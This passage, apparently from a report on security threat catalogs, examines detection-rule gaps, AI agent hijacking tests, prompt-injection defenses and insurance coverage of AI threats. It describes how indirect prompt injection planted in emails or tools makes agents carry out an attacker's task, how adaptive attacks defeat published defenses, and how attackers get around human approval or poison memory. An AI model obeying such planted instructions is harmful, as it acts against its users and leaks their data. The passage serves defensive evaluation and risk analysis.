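None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Some techniques look so much like normal activity that a rule would raise too many false alarms. Others take place outside the customer's computers, where these products can't detect them, and still others can't be detected without knowledge of a particular company. A vendor could improve its coverage by adding rules for these techniques, but its customers might only get more false alarms.

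Products that detect the same threat can also differ in their ATT&CK coverage. Virkud and colleagues examined 37 threats, such as particular malware, that were each targeted by a specific rule in at least two rule sets. The vendors often gave the same behavior different ATT&CK labels, which the researchers considered equally valid. An auditor could therefore record a gap at one company and none at another, although both would detect the attack. The researchers conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how much a product can detect.

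The opposite error is more dangerous, where a company has a rule for a technique but still misses an attack that uses it. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that products' success at detecting the same technique varied greatly between evaluations, and attributed this to differences in how the attacker carried out the technique.

### The agent hijacking tests

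US government tests show how large the difference within one catalog entry can be. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, described the tests in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent works on an ordinary task for its user and comes across text in which an attacker has planted instructions for a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than the previous version had.

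CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of tasks from one simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of a particular workplace.

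All these attacks belonged to a class that OWASP and MITRE had both listed in 2023. A company could have tested for every class in every catalog and still have badly misjudged its risk if it had used only the older attacks. The tests included no added defenses, so the result reflects only the model's own resistance. It suggests that training a model against known attacks may mainly teach it to resist those attacks.

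Repeated attempts also help the attacker. CAISI selected five harmful tasks and found an average success rate of 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently, and a single average doesn't distinguish those attacks from ones that nearly always succeed.

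Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet have faced a much larger test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the contest, reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include failed experiments by participants of all abilities, so they aren't comparable with the 81% for CAISI's best attack.

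Added defenses have the same weakness when their developers test them only against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses. The developers of most of these had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers adjusted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defenses and found that some of the best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks that changed in response to the defense.

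The latter paper also provides the best evidence that gaps can weaken a defense. It found that a model trained on examples of attacks remains vulnerable when the examples leave out some of the strategies attackers use. But those strategies are ways of carrying out prompt injection, and catalogs mostly don't go into that much detail. Perfecting OWASP's ten categories would therefore not necessarily improve the examples within any of them.

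Old attacks can also make a newer model look safer than it is. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier methods of training one model to attack another found no successful attacks on leading models. However, OpenAI has reported success with an unreleased attacker called GPT-Red.

### Insurance terms

Insurers have adopted the catalogs less completely than people assume when they argue that gaps weaken defenses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 55 threats, many of them from OWASP's lists and ATLAS, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged what insurers had publicly said.

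| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Coverage is unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| The insurer excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| The insurer takes no clear position, or the product is unrelated | 969 | 67.8% |

The figure for claimed coverage is an upper limit, because the researchers relied partly on marketing material and didn't examine signed policies. An insurer that advertises protection against a threat may still refuse a claim.

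Leung and colleagues report that several insurers use catalogs as evidence when deciding whether to cover a company and at what price. But insurers don't revise their policies whenever a catalog changes. A separate OWASP project published a list of ten risks from agents' skills in March 2026, and none of the products in the study had updated its wording to reflect it.

A company may still be insured against those risks, because some policies use general terms such as "AI agent failure". The researchers counted a threat as covered when such a term plausibly included it. General wording can also remove coverage. One exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley ruled out 39 of the 55 threats. So a company can't tell from a missing catalog entry whether its insurer will pay.

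Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found little relation between how often a problem occurs and how many products cover it. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, but the incident data contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Better catalogs might help insurers describe risks, but they would still need data on how often those risks lead to losses.

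None of the insurance products explicitly covered or excluded the combination that made EchoLeak possible: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The researchers advise companies to remove one of the three before relying on insurance.

### Defenses that don't need the attack's name

That advice works even for attacks that no catalog lists. If an agent can't send data out, an attacker can't use it to steal data, whether the hostile instruction came from an email, a tool's description or a source nobody had considered. For the small firm's email assistant, removing the ability to send messages closes five of the 15 routes, one from each entrance. If the analyst had overlooked a sixth entrance, the same change would also close the route from there to an outgoing message.

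OWASP advises teams to assume that the model will be fooled. A team that follows this advice spends less effort on recognizing each attack and more on deciding what the agent is allowed to do if one succeeds. How an attack is classified then matters less, because many different attacks end in the same few harmful actions.

Early tests support using ordinary program code to check a model's answers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defenses against an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets got past this check in 15,000 attacks.

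If those attacks were independent, the true success rate would be below about one in 5,000, with 95% confidence. But another attacker might find a method that this one never tried. Protecting a few known secrets is also easier than protecting a company's mail, because the program can look for specific text. It would have more trouble telling whether an email to a supplier contains something the supplier shouldn't see.

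Limits on an agent's actions need similar tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such limits against a strong attacker who knows the rules in advance. The attacker would look for flaws in the rules, forge the labels that show where data came from, and try to persuade people to approve harmful actions. The paper leaves open whether these defenses will hold up better than earlier ones did. That caution is justified because Microsoft's testers succeeded most often by getting around human approval.

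Skilled attackers and testers don't need a catalog to find new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human testers succeeded in every scenario of one comparison, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. Developers now use open competitions to get this kind of testing regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a contest that had run six times since late 2025 and a separate program that pays people for successful attacks. Participants receive harmful outcomes to aim for and can choose their own methods.

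Most companies can't afford months of work by expert attackers, and a small team may need a list to know where to start. The contests described here concentrate on indirect prompt injection, so their participants may reveal many new wordings of that attack but little about others, such as a forged message between agents.

A team also has to know which actions to limit. Before researchers demonstrated memory poisoning, few developers would have thought that saving a note needed as much care as sending a payment. A catalog entry for memory poisoning can prompt a developer to limit what an agent saves to memory, even if the entry lists none of the wordings an attacker will use.

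An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. Zenity's attack on Copilot made it give a user the wrong bank details for a supplier. An assistant that can only answer questions could do the same, so taking away Copilot's tools wouldn't keep the company from paying the wrong account. The company would need to confirm bank details through another channel before paying, and someone has to think of the attack to see why that check is necessary.
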